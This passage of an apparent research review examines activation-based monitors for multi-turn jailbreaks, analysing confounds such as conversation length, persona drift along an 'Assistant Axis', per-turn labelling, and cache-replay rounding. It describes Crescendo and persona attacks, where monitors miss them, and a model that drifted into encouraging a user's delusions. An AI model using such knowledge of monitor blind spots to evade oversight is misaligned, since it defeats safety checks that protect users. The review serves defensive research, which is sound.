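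Even a 2.4% false-positive rate can be high in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with the published rates raises about 27 false alarms for every attack it catches.

The LMSYS labels are also an imperfect measure of multi-turn attacks. A turn counts as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation system flagged the message, so the detector partly learns to reproduce a text filter's decisions. This labeling treats a user who makes one openly offensive request as an attacker and misses attackers whose messages all pass the filter.

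#### Leaving out one source

Kulkarni checked whether the detector works on unfamiliar attacks by leaving one source at a time out of training and testing the detector on that source. The ranges cover the four models.

| Source left out | Test conversations | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
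| SafeDialBench | SafeDialBench | 0% | – |
| None | All three | 85–89% | 2–4% |

The detectors caught at least 99.5% of the attacks in SafeDialBench when their training data included the benchmark, but none when it didn't. SafeDialBench contains no harmless conversations, so a detector that had only learned to recognise the benchmark's style would produce the same results. Adding harmless conversations in the same style would test this.

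The results also raise doubts about path length as a general sign of attack. If attacks reliably moved the state further than harmless conversations did, the history features should have helped the detector recognise at least some attacks from a new source. What counts as a long path seems to depend on the collection.

#### Labelling whole conversations

On the synthetic data, labelling turns individually greatly reduced false positives. With these labels, the detectors caught 96% to 98% of attacks and flagged 0.5% to 2% of harmless conversations. When Kulkarni labelled every turn of an attack as adversarial, the detectors caught 100% of attacks but flagged 50% to 59% of harmless conversations.

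In the synthetic attacks, the first adversarial turn comes on average about 81% of the way through the conversation. Labelling the whole conversation as adversarial therefore mislabels many ordinary opening questions. The classifier learns to flag similar questions, and one flagged turn is enough to flag a harmless conversation.

Kulkarni concludes that the three labels are essential. The experiment supports labelling each turn, but it doesn't show that the "pivoting" label is needed, because it introduced that label and per-turn labelling together. Comparing per-turn labelling with and without "pivoting" would isolate that label's effect.

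#### Moving to another model

A detector trained on one model's activations generally can't be used on another, because the vectors may have different lengths and their entries have different meanings. The five history features are available for any model, so Kulkarni tested whether a classifier using only those would transfer. Kulkarni measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 was between 62.7% and 73.1% on the model used for training and averaged 50.4% on the others. Classifiers for Mistral and Llama transferred partly, and Gemma's did not transfer.

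One likely reason is that distances have no common unit across models, so a drift of 50 may be ordinary in one model and extreme in another. Dividing each distance by the model's typical drift in harmless chats might help, though the scores were low even when the model stayed the same. If Kulkarni calculated F1 by conversation, most of the classifiers could hardly have done better than flagging every conversation in the mixed test set, which would give an F1 of about 70%.

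NeuroFilter's probes had a milder version of this problem. Single-turn probes trained on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B lost accuracy in most layers when applied to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. A provider may therefore have to retrain its detector after updating the same model.

### When more context hides the attack

A detector can also use history by scoring more of the conversation at once. Sheta and colleagues tested this by varying how many consecutive user messages their gradient-based detector scored together. They used 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and 2,000 conversations from WildChat, another collection of real chats. The two sets had similar distributions of conversation length.

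In Llama 3.1 8B, more context made detection worse. The AUROC was 0.810 with one message at a time, 0.761 with three and 0.738 with all the user messages together. Using single messages also worked better on conversations with at least seven user turns, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.741. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the few that come close to the harmful goal.

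The pattern did not hold in Qwen2.5-7B, where the full set of messages did best. But even the full set had an AUROC of only 0.591, and the smaller windows scored between 0.555 and 0.573, so none of the settings was much use. On successful Crescendo attacks against Llama, the three-message window had an AUROC of 0.305, which means the detector usually scored these attacks as less harmful than ordinary chats.

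The choice of harmless conversations also mattered here. With synthetic ones, the three-message window had an AUROC of 0.984, and its threshold flagged 8.7% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Kulkarni's detector reads a different signal but had a very similar result on LMSYS, so synthetic chats seem to be a poor substitute for real ones when setting a threshold.

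#### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied dilution on a larger scale in probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations about cyberattacks, then inserted harmful requests into collections of code to create prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens has little chance of detecting such a request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. An attention probe can give the request's tokens more weight, but the other tokens can still outweigh them in a long prompt. If each of the 100 tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they receive about 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

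The team's preferred design calculates a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest, so harmless text outside a window can't dilute that window's score. The table compares this design with three others.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
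| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |

The last row shows the risk of relying on a maximum. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to get a high score by chance. Averaging over a short window reduces this risk, because several neighbouring tokens must score highly together. Kulkarni's rule of flagging a conversation after one suspicious turn has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

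Attackers can adapt to detectors that read activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The window probe nearly solved the problem of long prompts, but it still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. It also flagged more harmless conversations than the attention probe did, but the percentages suggest that there were only 61 harmless conversations, so the difference is about five. The attacks in this set become openly malicious by the end, so the probe can't have missed all of them because the harmful request stayed disguised. None of these probes compares a state with an earlier one, so the study doesn't show whether features such as path length would have caught the missed attacks.

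## What else could produce the same change in activations?

Kulkarni's detector flagged most harmless conversations when it used only distances, so attacks are not the only cause of a long path through activation space. If a study's attacks differ from its harmless conversations in length, topic, or who writes the user's messages, a classifier can separate the two groups without detecting anything specific to attacks.

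### Conversation length

Path length is the sum of the step lengths, so it grows with every turn. Suppose that every step in two conversations has length 5 and is at right angles to all the others, which is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions. The net displacement after k steps is then 5√k, by Pythagoras' theorem.

| States recorded | Steps | Path length | Average step | Net displacement | Directness |
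|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 13.2 | 0.38 |

The second conversation's path is three and a half times as long, although the model's state changes by the same amount at each turn in both conversations. Dividing by path length doesn't remove the problem, because directness works out as 1/√k, which falls as the conversation gets longer. The average step stays the same only because the example makes every step equal. If the state moves less once a chat has settled on a subject, longer chats will have a lower average step.

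*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models. Each attack ended when a judge model scored a reply above 0.8 for meeting the harmful objective, or after eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. They then trained classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of each conversation's path.

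These paths consist of text embeddings. One encoder weighted the words in each message by how rare they were, and the other was a separate embedding model. Neither used the internal states of the models under attack, so the results aren't direct evidence about those states. But the formulas for path length, displacement and directness are the same for activations, and these measures depend on the number of steps in the same way.

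The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always used all eight, so the number of turns was almost enough to tell them apart. Removing the turn count from the classifiers' inputs made practically no difference, because they could use path length instead. In this dataset a long path is a sign of a failed attack, whereas in Kulkarni's detectors it was a sign of any attack, successful or not. Long paths go with failure here because of the rule for ending an attack, and a different rule could weaken or reverse that association.

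When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of each conversation, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best classifier caught about 68% of the successes, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failures.

Equalising the lengths also removed most of the successful attacks from the test, because it excluded conversations with fewer than six turns. Of the 2,926 conversations that remained, 21.9% were successes. The test thus kept about 640 of the original 5,240 successful attacks, but nearly all of the 2,290 failures. The lower AUROC therefore applies only to successful attacks that lasted at least six turns. The test can't show whether a model's activations follow a recognisably different path when an attack succeeds after two turns than when the model resists for six.

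The same problem affects the paper's calculation that length accounts for 95.1% of the separation between successes and failures. The calculation compares the AUROC before and after the cut, so it counts any effect of losing the quick successes as an effect of length. It also assumes that length follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, although every failure lasted exactly eight turns.

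Even the remaining signal may not come from how the attack unfolds. The success rate ranged from 48% against GPT-OSS-120B to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B, so a feature that reveals which model wrote the replies would help predict the outcome.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

Some topics change a model's internal state more than others, even in conversations of equal length. The clearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis, which runs from role-playing to the model's usual helpful manner.

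To find the axis, the researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that didn't play the role. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens in the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself, then subtracted the average vector for fully played roles from the result.

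A difference between two averages always gives some direction, whether or not the model uses it. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without using the assistant's position. In all three models they tested, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay at one end, with ghost and bard at the other.

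In the simulated conversations described earlier, which involved no jailbreaks, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help but drifted away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and with three different models playing the user, so it doesn't depend on one particular simulated user. But the curves are averages over conversations, and the later points include only conversations that lasted that long, so they don't show how steadily any single conversation moved.

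The model consistently stayed near the assistant end when users asked technical questions or requested checklists or edits, and moved away when they disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

A study that compared fictional role-play attacks with coding chats might therefore find a large difference along this axis that had little to do with harm. An attack made up of practical how-to questions could also leave the model near the assistant end, even though the attack was harmful. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of insider-trading information. Its state moved far from the assistant end, then returned as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Before the return, the model consistently answered unethical questions, but afterward it refused the next one in half of the attempts.

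#### Does drift lead to harmful replies?

Lu and colleagues tested the connection in two-turn conversations to keep length constant. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles while answering one of ten unrelated questions, and in the second it received a harmful question. They combined each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions and compared the model's position on the axis in the first turn with how often it gave a harmful answer in the second.

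The correlation between position and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies at the assistant end. Farther away, the role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

Distance from the usual assistant is therefore a sign of risk but a poor measure of it. These openings also came from system prompts that assigned a role, not from long conversations in which the model drifted by itself. Lu and colleagues describe a few long conversations in which drift came with harmful replies, including one in which the model encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI. No one was attacking the model there either. A monitor that flagged that conversation would have detected a real problem, but labeling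 the user an attacker would be a mistake.

### Conversations between two models

Models can also settle into their own characteristic way of talking without a simulated user leading them there. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) first had two copies of the same model hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They embedded each reply as a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for its topic. This removed what the replies on a topic had in common and left differences between models and turns. Like Ozmen and Majumdar, they measured text, not activations.

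The models' average paths started close together and separated over the 20 turns, and each model ended in its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points. The models still separated when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds.

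The study's main numerical score is weaker evidence that the regions exist than the neutral and repeated debates. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the study interprets values above one as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never be below one. Two models with identical endpoints would score two, and four of the eight models in the study scored between 1.50 and 1.84.

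Ko and Geiping then paired different models. If s(A) is where model A ends when it talks to itself, s(B) is the same for model B, and m(A) is where A ends when it talks to B, the pull of B on A is

α = [m(A) − s(A)]·[s(B) − s(A)] / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖².

A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved the full distance. The average pull was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku, so some models are much more easily influenced than others. Most of the paired models ended closer together than they did when talking to themselves, by an average of 23.6%.

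In studies of attacks, a language model often plays the user. If one model writes the attacks and another writes the harmless conversations, the tested model's activations may differ because its partners differed. A detector could then learn to recognise the partner instead of the attack. This may partly explain why Kulkarni's detectors failed on attacks from sources absent from their training data, although Ko and Geiping's text embeddings can't show whether activations also separate by partner. The simplest precaution is to have the same model write both the attacks and the harmless conversations.

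### Matching length and subject

Sheta and colleagues' detector looked nearly perfect with synthetic harmless conversations but did much worse with real ones. The synthetic set had 183 conversations, mostly two turns long, about ordinary subjects such as cooking and travel. The real ones had the same distribution of lengths as the attacks and included emotionally intense and policy-sensitive discussions. Because both length and content changed, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the drop.

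A different problem with real conversations is that some of them aren't harmless. Sheta and colleagues checked their sample by hand and found jailbreak templates and other text that looked like attacks. They kept these conversations as a normal part of real traffic, which is reasonable for estimating how many alarms a detector would raise. But some of the alarms counted as false positives may be correct.

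A researcher can instead create harmless conversations to rule out particular shortcuts. The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes 388 harmless conversations with the same structure as attacks, and 278 long ones to stop a detector from treating length as a sign of attack. Another 390 contain polite follow-up messages, because detectors can confuse a user's thanks with the way an attacker replies to a refusal. The benchmark also includes 190 discussions of security testing, which use dangerous-sounding words for an ordinary purpose.

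When researchers compare activations, the conversations should have similar numbers of tokens as well as the same number of turns. Eight short questions and eight pasted documents both make eight turns, but the last token comes much later with the documents, and its vector may differ for that reason alone. If researchers can't match token counts, they can compare states at the same turn, as Liang and colleagues did, and check whether the result holds for attacks that ended early as well as late.

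#### The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that controls for subject and for who writes the user's messages. They started with 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity, and 400 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. The same automated agent played the user in both groups and pursued each request in 20 separate conversations, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues.

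For a harmful request, the agent proposes several next questions, sends them to the target model and continues from the most promising reply. If the target refuses or gives an unhelpful answer, the agent goes back and tries a different route. After each reply, an evaluator judges whether the conversation now contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim. The search ends at the first turn that meets this standard, and the dataset records that turn.

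Existing filters did badly on these conversations. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the attacks. Shen and colleagues trained a monitor called TurnGate, which reads the text of the conversation and the proposed reply before the user sees that reply. TurnGate missed 17.7% of the attacks and stopped 16.6% of the harmless dialogues. In another 40.9% of the attacks, it intervened before the turn the evaluator had marked.

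The dataset would be useful for comparing activations, but it leaves some differences uncontrolled. It matches conversations on subject and wording, so a study of path length would still have to equalise the lengths. Each harmful conversation ends as soon as it becomes dangerous, while a harmless one ends when the agent has what it was looking for. The recorded paths also omit routes the agent abandoned after a refusal. If a real attacker kept typing in the same chat, those refusals would stay in the model's context.

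### Labelling each turn

Kulkarni's experiments showed that labelling every turn of an attack as harmful can produce many false alarms. The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset avoids this problem by labelling every turn before the decisive one as safe to answer.

Shen and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion, which is that training with one label per dialogue is consistently worse than training with a label for each turn.

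| Training method | Harmless dialogues stopped | Attacks missed | Attacks stopped too early | Attacks stopped at the marked turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per dialogue | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| A label for each turn | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| A label for each turn, with important turns weighted more heavily | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |

With plain turn labels, the monitor stopped far fewer harmless dialogues but missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks. An attack has several safe turns and only one decisive turn, so a monitor can label most turns correctly by labeling every turn safe. Turn labels helped overall only when training gave extra weight to the turns where a mistake mattered more.

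The label should also match the point at which the researcher reads the activations. Whether a turn becomes dangerous in this dataset depends on the model's reply, because a vague answer to a pointed question may give the attacker nothing useful. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply exists, can at best predict what the model will say, so some of its errors may reflect chance variation in the reply. A label for the user's request would suit a reading at the end of the prompt, and a label for the completed turn would suit a reading over the reply.

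### Holding out whole sources

Shen and colleagues put all 20 conversations from a given starting request in either the training data or the test data. This avoids the kind of overlap that may have inflated the accuracy of NeuroFilter's single-turn probe.

They also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other, which is a harder test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks missed | Harmless dialogues stopped |
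|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

Changing the subject more than doubled the share of missed attacks in both directions, even though the harmless conversations used the same technical terms as the harmful ones. Matching the vocabulary didn't stop the monitor from learning features specific to one subject. This test is milder than Kulkarni's, which left out an entire source, because the same agent wrote the conversations on both subjects. A strict test would change the subject, the attack method and the author of the user's messages one at a time, to show which of the three the monitor relied on, and then change them all together.

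### Changing one message at a time

Matching groups can only reduce the known differences between them. A branching design removes most of these differences by continuing the same conversation in two ways. Because later text can't alter earlier states, the two branches have identical states up to the split. Any difference at the next measurement must come from the new message.

This is a clean test of the message, but it doesn't show what the earlier conversation contributed. To measure that, the researcher needs two histories and two final messages, in all four combinations. One history could be the lead-up from a gradual attack, and the other a harmless conversation on the same topic with the same number of tokens. One final message would ask for the next step in the attack, and the other would ask for something harmless. Suppose the projections on a harm direction at the end of the final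 message are as follows.

| History | Attack's next message | Harmless message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-up from an attack | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless, same topic | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In this invented example, the attack's message raises the projection by 1 after the harmless history and by 3 after the attack's lead-up. The difference of 2 measures how much the lead-up changes how the model represents that particular request. It can't come from the wording of the message, which is the same in both rows, or from a general effect of the history, which would have changed the harmless message's projection too.

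If the two differences were equal, the newest message would account for the whole effect, and the attack's gradual build-up would add nothing along this direction. The same design would help explain Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis, because pairing every history with every message separates their effects, which the regression in that study couldn't do.

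The agent used to build the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset already creates some of these branches, because it tries several questions from the same history. Those questions all serve the same harmful aim, so a researcher would have to add harmless alternatives. The researcher would also need to check whether the harm direction still represents harm in later turns, because Lampinen and colleagues showed that what a probe measures can change during a conversation.

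### Detecting an attack, predicting its success and finding the cause

Even with good controls, a study can answer only the question that its comparison allows.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Is this conversation an attack? | Attacks and harmless conversations |
| Will this attack succeed? | Successful and failed attacks |
| Did a change in the model's state make it succeed? | The same attack with and without a change to that state |

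Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.61 using only the first two turns, when every success in the six-turn pool was still at least four turns away. Something in the opening predicts the outcome slightly better than chance. They suggest using the method to flag jailbreaks in progress, but they had no harmless conversations to measure how often it would flag ordinary users. A live monitor also wouldn't know at the second turn which conversations would last six turns.

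They report that Llama Guard 4 fell to chance on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.49 after four turns. Every conversation in the pool was an attack, so a perfect attack detector would flag them all and would also score 0.5 at predicting which ones succeed. The task is therefore not a fair test of a safety filter. The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, by contrast, contains successful attacks and harmless dialogues but no failed attacks, so researchers can use it to study detection but not what makes an attack succeed.

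Neither comparison can show that the change in the model's state causes it to comply. A persuasive message may change the state and also make the model comply, without the change in state leading to the compliance. To test for causation, researchers have to change the state while keeping the messages the same.

Lu and colleagues did this with a method that they call activation capping. Let v be a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, and τ the lowest position on the axis that the researchers allow. They replace each activation h with

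h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If h is (1,4), v is (1,0) and τ is 3, the projection h·v is 1, which is 2 below the limit. The formula adds 2 along the axis and gives (3,4). An activation of (5,4) has a projection of 5, which is above the limit, so the formula leaves it unchanged. The edit therefore affects only states that have moved too far from the assistant, and changes them only along the axis.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to take on a persona willing to answer a harmful question. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping eight layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose these layers and limits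 from many combinations, partly based on how well they worked on such prompts, so the reduction on new prompts may be smaller.

This is good evidence that moving away from the assistant end helps persona jailbreaks succeed. Those attacks, however, put the persona in the system prompt and don't build up over several turns. Lu and colleagues also replayed the user messages from a few long conversations with capping applied. The replies became safer, for example encouraging an isolated user to talk to other people. But the researchers had picked these conversations because the originals went wrong.

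To test directly whether drift caused a gradual attack to succeed, researchers could take a conversation that ended in a harmful reply, move the state at the last turn back to its first-turn position along the chosen direction, and have the model answer again. They would also need to try an equally large edit along an unrelated direction, since any large edit might disrupt a harmful reply, and to apply the original edit to harmless conversations. If the model started refusing those too, the edit would have made it more cautious in general, and its refusal of the attack would be weak evidence that drift had caused the original failure.

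## Does rerunning a transcript recover the state the model was in?

Researchers often keep only the text of a conversation and run it through the model later. With exact arithmetic, this would reproduce the original states as long as the model processed the same tokens. But computers round numbers, so every state in the rerun may differ slightly. The transcript may also leave out text that was in the live cache, or include text that wasn't, in which case the rerun produces the states for a different conversation.

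### Why the order of addition matters

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats, which keep only a few significant digits. One of these formats, BF16, keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which BF16 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. But 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, which BF16 can store. The same problem starts at 2,048 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and only at about 16.8 million in the 32-bit format FP32.

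Computing a key or value means adding up thousands of products. The software may use different routines for prefill and for generating a reply token by token, and these can group the additions differently. The same token can then get slightly different keys and values, and the difference carries over to every later token that attends to it.

A small difference changes the text only if two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. But once the two runs pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the rest of their output can differ greatly.

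### Generating with and without a cache

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared replies generated with a cache to replies generated without one, where the model reprocessed the entire text before each new token. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B on 700 school maths problems, using five random seeds and three ways of choosing the next token. This gave 31,500 pairs of replies in FP16, with each reply up to 128 tokens long. The two replies differed in every pair, even when the model always took the most likely token.

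They then ran 600 problems per model in FP32, for 32 tokens each. The models chose exactly the same tokens with and without the cache. This supports the idea that rounding causes the differences, since switching to FP32 changes the precision but not the method.

However, rounding may not be the only cause of the 100% figure. Chodavarapu and Xu measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged between 10.7 and 12.8 in the main experiment but was only 0.11 to 0.12 in the FP16 half of the precision test, where about 1% of tokens changed.

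Longer replies could account for some of this gap, because predictions differ a lot once the texts differ. But in the main experiment most pairs differed at the first generated token, even though the paper reports that prefill gave identical states in both runs. Rounding should rarely change the first token, so some other difference between the two programs may have contributed. The FP32 test can't rule that out, because its FP16 half did not reproduce the large divergence. The study also found that replies were more often correct with the cache in eight of nine conditions, but accuracy was only 1.1% to 6.6% throughout, so this is weak evidence about whether caching helps.

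To find where the difference was stored, Chodavarapu and Xu copied residual-stream vectors from the run with a cache into the run without one. If the residual stream carried the difference, the two runs' predictions should have become more similar. Copying one layer at a time had a median effect of almost zero. Copying all layers at once increased the difference between the predictions by an average of 2.6% to 5.3%, depending on the model. They concluded that the cache must carry the difference.

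This is an argument by elimination, as the researchers acknowledge. The test was also unlikely to succeed because they copied the vectors at only one step. A run without a cache recomputes everything at the next step, so the copied vectors would have disappeared unless they had already changed the token chosen at that step. A direct test would replace the cache itself.

### Identical tokens, different continuations

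Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, ran that test in an experiment closer to how researchers rerun a transcript. The 14-billion-parameter model, derived from Qwen2.5, writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and gives a final answer. On 200 difficult science questions, Lorup paused it just before it wrote the merged reasoning, when its context held between 1,025 and 5,080 tokens. The model then continued once from its live cache and once from a new cache built by prefilling the same tokens.

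In BF16, the continuations from the live and prefilled caches differed for 166 of the 200 questions. They always began with the same token and typically separated after 88 tokens. The final answer changed for 49 questions, and in 20 of those cases only one of the two answers was correct. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the two methods would look equivalent if compared only on accuracy. The model answered 93 questions correctly from the live cache and 95 from the prefilled one, a difference of one percentage point (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +5.5).

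#### How replicas separate noise from a real difference

Two runs of the same program can give different results, for instance if the hardware adds numbers in a different order each time. If repeating the prefill had changed 150 of the 200 continuations, the 166 differences between the live and prefilled caches would have been mostly noise and shown little about how the cache was built.

Lorup therefore continued from two replicas of each cache. For the live cache, the second replica was an exact copy, which tests whether continuing from the same state always gives the same text. For the prefilled cache, the second replica came from a separate prefill run, which also tests whether prefill builds the same state each time. Both pairs matched exactly on all 200 questions, so this setup had no noise, and all 166 differences came from how the cache was built.

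The replicas also show why repeating a rerun is a poor check. If two reruns of a transcript give identical activations, the rerun is repeatable, but both may still differ from the live state.

#### Holding the tokens fixed while changing the precision

Lorup found no differences in FP32, but the first version of this comparison was flawed because the model wrote its reasoning separately in each precision and produced the same tokens in both for only one question. The FP32 contexts might have shown no differences only because they were less sensitive to small errors.

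In a second experiment, Lorup saved the 200 contexts from the BF16 run and used them in both precisions. Because the tokens were now fixed in advance, Lorup had to imitate the "live" cache by feeding them to the model one at a time.

| Comparison on the same 200 contexts | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that differed between replicas of the same cache | 0 | 0 |
| Continuations that differed between token-by-token and prefilled caches | 166 | 0 |
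| Final answers that differed | 49 | 0 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Median difference between the caches, relative to their size | 1.2% | 0.0004% |

The caches were never exactly equal, even in FP32, but at that precision the differences were too small to change any of these continuations. With 200 questions, the true rate of changed continuations could still be as high as about 1.9%.

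Lorup also checked whether feeding tokens one at a time reproduces live generation. In 12 new runs, the resulting cache matched the live one exactly in all 48 layers. For all 200 original contexts, the cache built this way led to the same continuation as the live cache.

Rerunning a transcript is useful for anyone who saved a conversation's tokens but not the model's states. It may recover the live state exactly if the tokens are processed in the same way as in the original run, on the same hardware and software. In a chat, the software usually prefills each user message and generates each reply token by token, so a faithful rerun would alternate between prefill and token-by-token processing. Lorup did not test this kind of chat.

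#### Swapping the caches

Lorup then swapped the complete caches between the two runs and left everything else unchanged, including the scores for the next token. On each of 24 questions where the continuations had differed, both runs now produced the text that the other had produced before the swap. On eight questions where the continuations had been the same, the swap never changed the text.

Lorup had chosen the 24 cases because they diverged, so a second test used a later version of the model and 48 contexts chosen only by length and question number. The continuations differed in 43 of the 48 contexts, and all 43 followed the transplanted cache.

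In theory this result was guaranteed, because the next token depends only on the cache and the newest token. The swap confirms that nothing else in the software was responsible. It doesn't show which layers matter, or whether the keys or the values do, because Lorup always moved the keys and values of all layers together. Both models belong to one family, and the main experiments used one type of graphics processor, so the 83% rate of changed continuations may not apply to other systems.

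Other users' requests can have a similar effect. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. In a small check with the standard Qwen2.5-14B model, Lorup ran ten prompts alone and in pairs. Three of the prompts gave different text, even though the server was using a setting that should make the output independent of the batch.

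### Reading a state and continuing from it

Neither study used attacks or measured probe scores. Their results show directly that continuing from a reconstructed state can change the text that follows, but the effect on probe scores has to be estimated.

Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and rounding shifts it by 1.2, the same proportion as in Lorup's BF16 caches. A projection onto any direction of length 1 can then change by at most 1.2. It will usually change much less, because the error is unlikely to point along the chosen direction. If the error were random, its typical size along one direction in 5,120 dimensions would be about 0.017. The measured drift between two turns could be off by up to 2.4, since both states contain an error. That hardly matters if the state moves by 40 between turns, but it could hide a movement of 2.

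So rounding probably doesn't explain the large effects in earlier experiments, such as the reversal of Gemma's scores on questions about chakras. Rounding matters more for small effects and for conversations that score close to a detector's threshold. The size of the error also varies between systems. In Lorup's BF16 runs, the largest difference in output scores was typically 0.44, about 20 times the largest that Zhang found.

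A small error can still mislead a classifier if it affects only one group of conversations. If researchers record attacks live but prefill harmless transcripts, the classifier may learn to recognise how each state was built. Building every state the same way avoids this problem.

Continuing from a reconstructed state requires more care. Suppose researchers rerun a successful jailbreak up to its last turn, edit the activations and find that the model now refuses. The model might have refused even without the edit, because the rerun started from a slightly different cache. To check this, researchers need to continue from the same reconstructed state without the edit and compare refusal rates over enough conversations. When an experiment splits one conversation into two branches, both should start from a copy of the same cache, because separate prefills of texts with different lengths may round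 the shared part differently.

### When the transcript leaves something out

Rerunning a transcript at higher precision can't recover the model's state if the live model attended to text that is missing from the transcript. Off-policy conversations pose a different problem, since the transcript is complete but another writer supplied the replies.

#### Removed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some chat templates delete this reasoning from earlier turns when a new message arrives. At turn 3, for example, the model can attend to its reasoning for that turn while it writes the answer. At turn 4, the template removes that reasoning, so the software must recompute the states for the turn 3 answer from the shorter text. The answer therefore has one set of states from when the model wrote it and another that the turn 4 message can attend to.

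Rerunning the transcript without reasoning gives only the second set. It can reproduce a reading at the end of the turn 4 prompt, but an average over the turn 3 answer will differ from what a live monitor would have recorded. To recover the live value, a researcher has to rerun turn 3 separately with its reasoning included. If the provider never released the reasoning, no rerun can recover that value.

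Software could also remove the reasoning from the transcript but leave it in the cache. Then even the reading at the end of the turn 4 prompt would be wrong.

#### Rolled-back steps

An AI agent may explore a plan that its application then rejects. The application deletes the rejected steps from the transcript and continues from an earlier point. If the application keeps using the same cache, the model can still attend to the deleted text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, call the missing guarantee "rollback consistency", meaning that undoing a step should restore both the transcript and the state that the model attends to.

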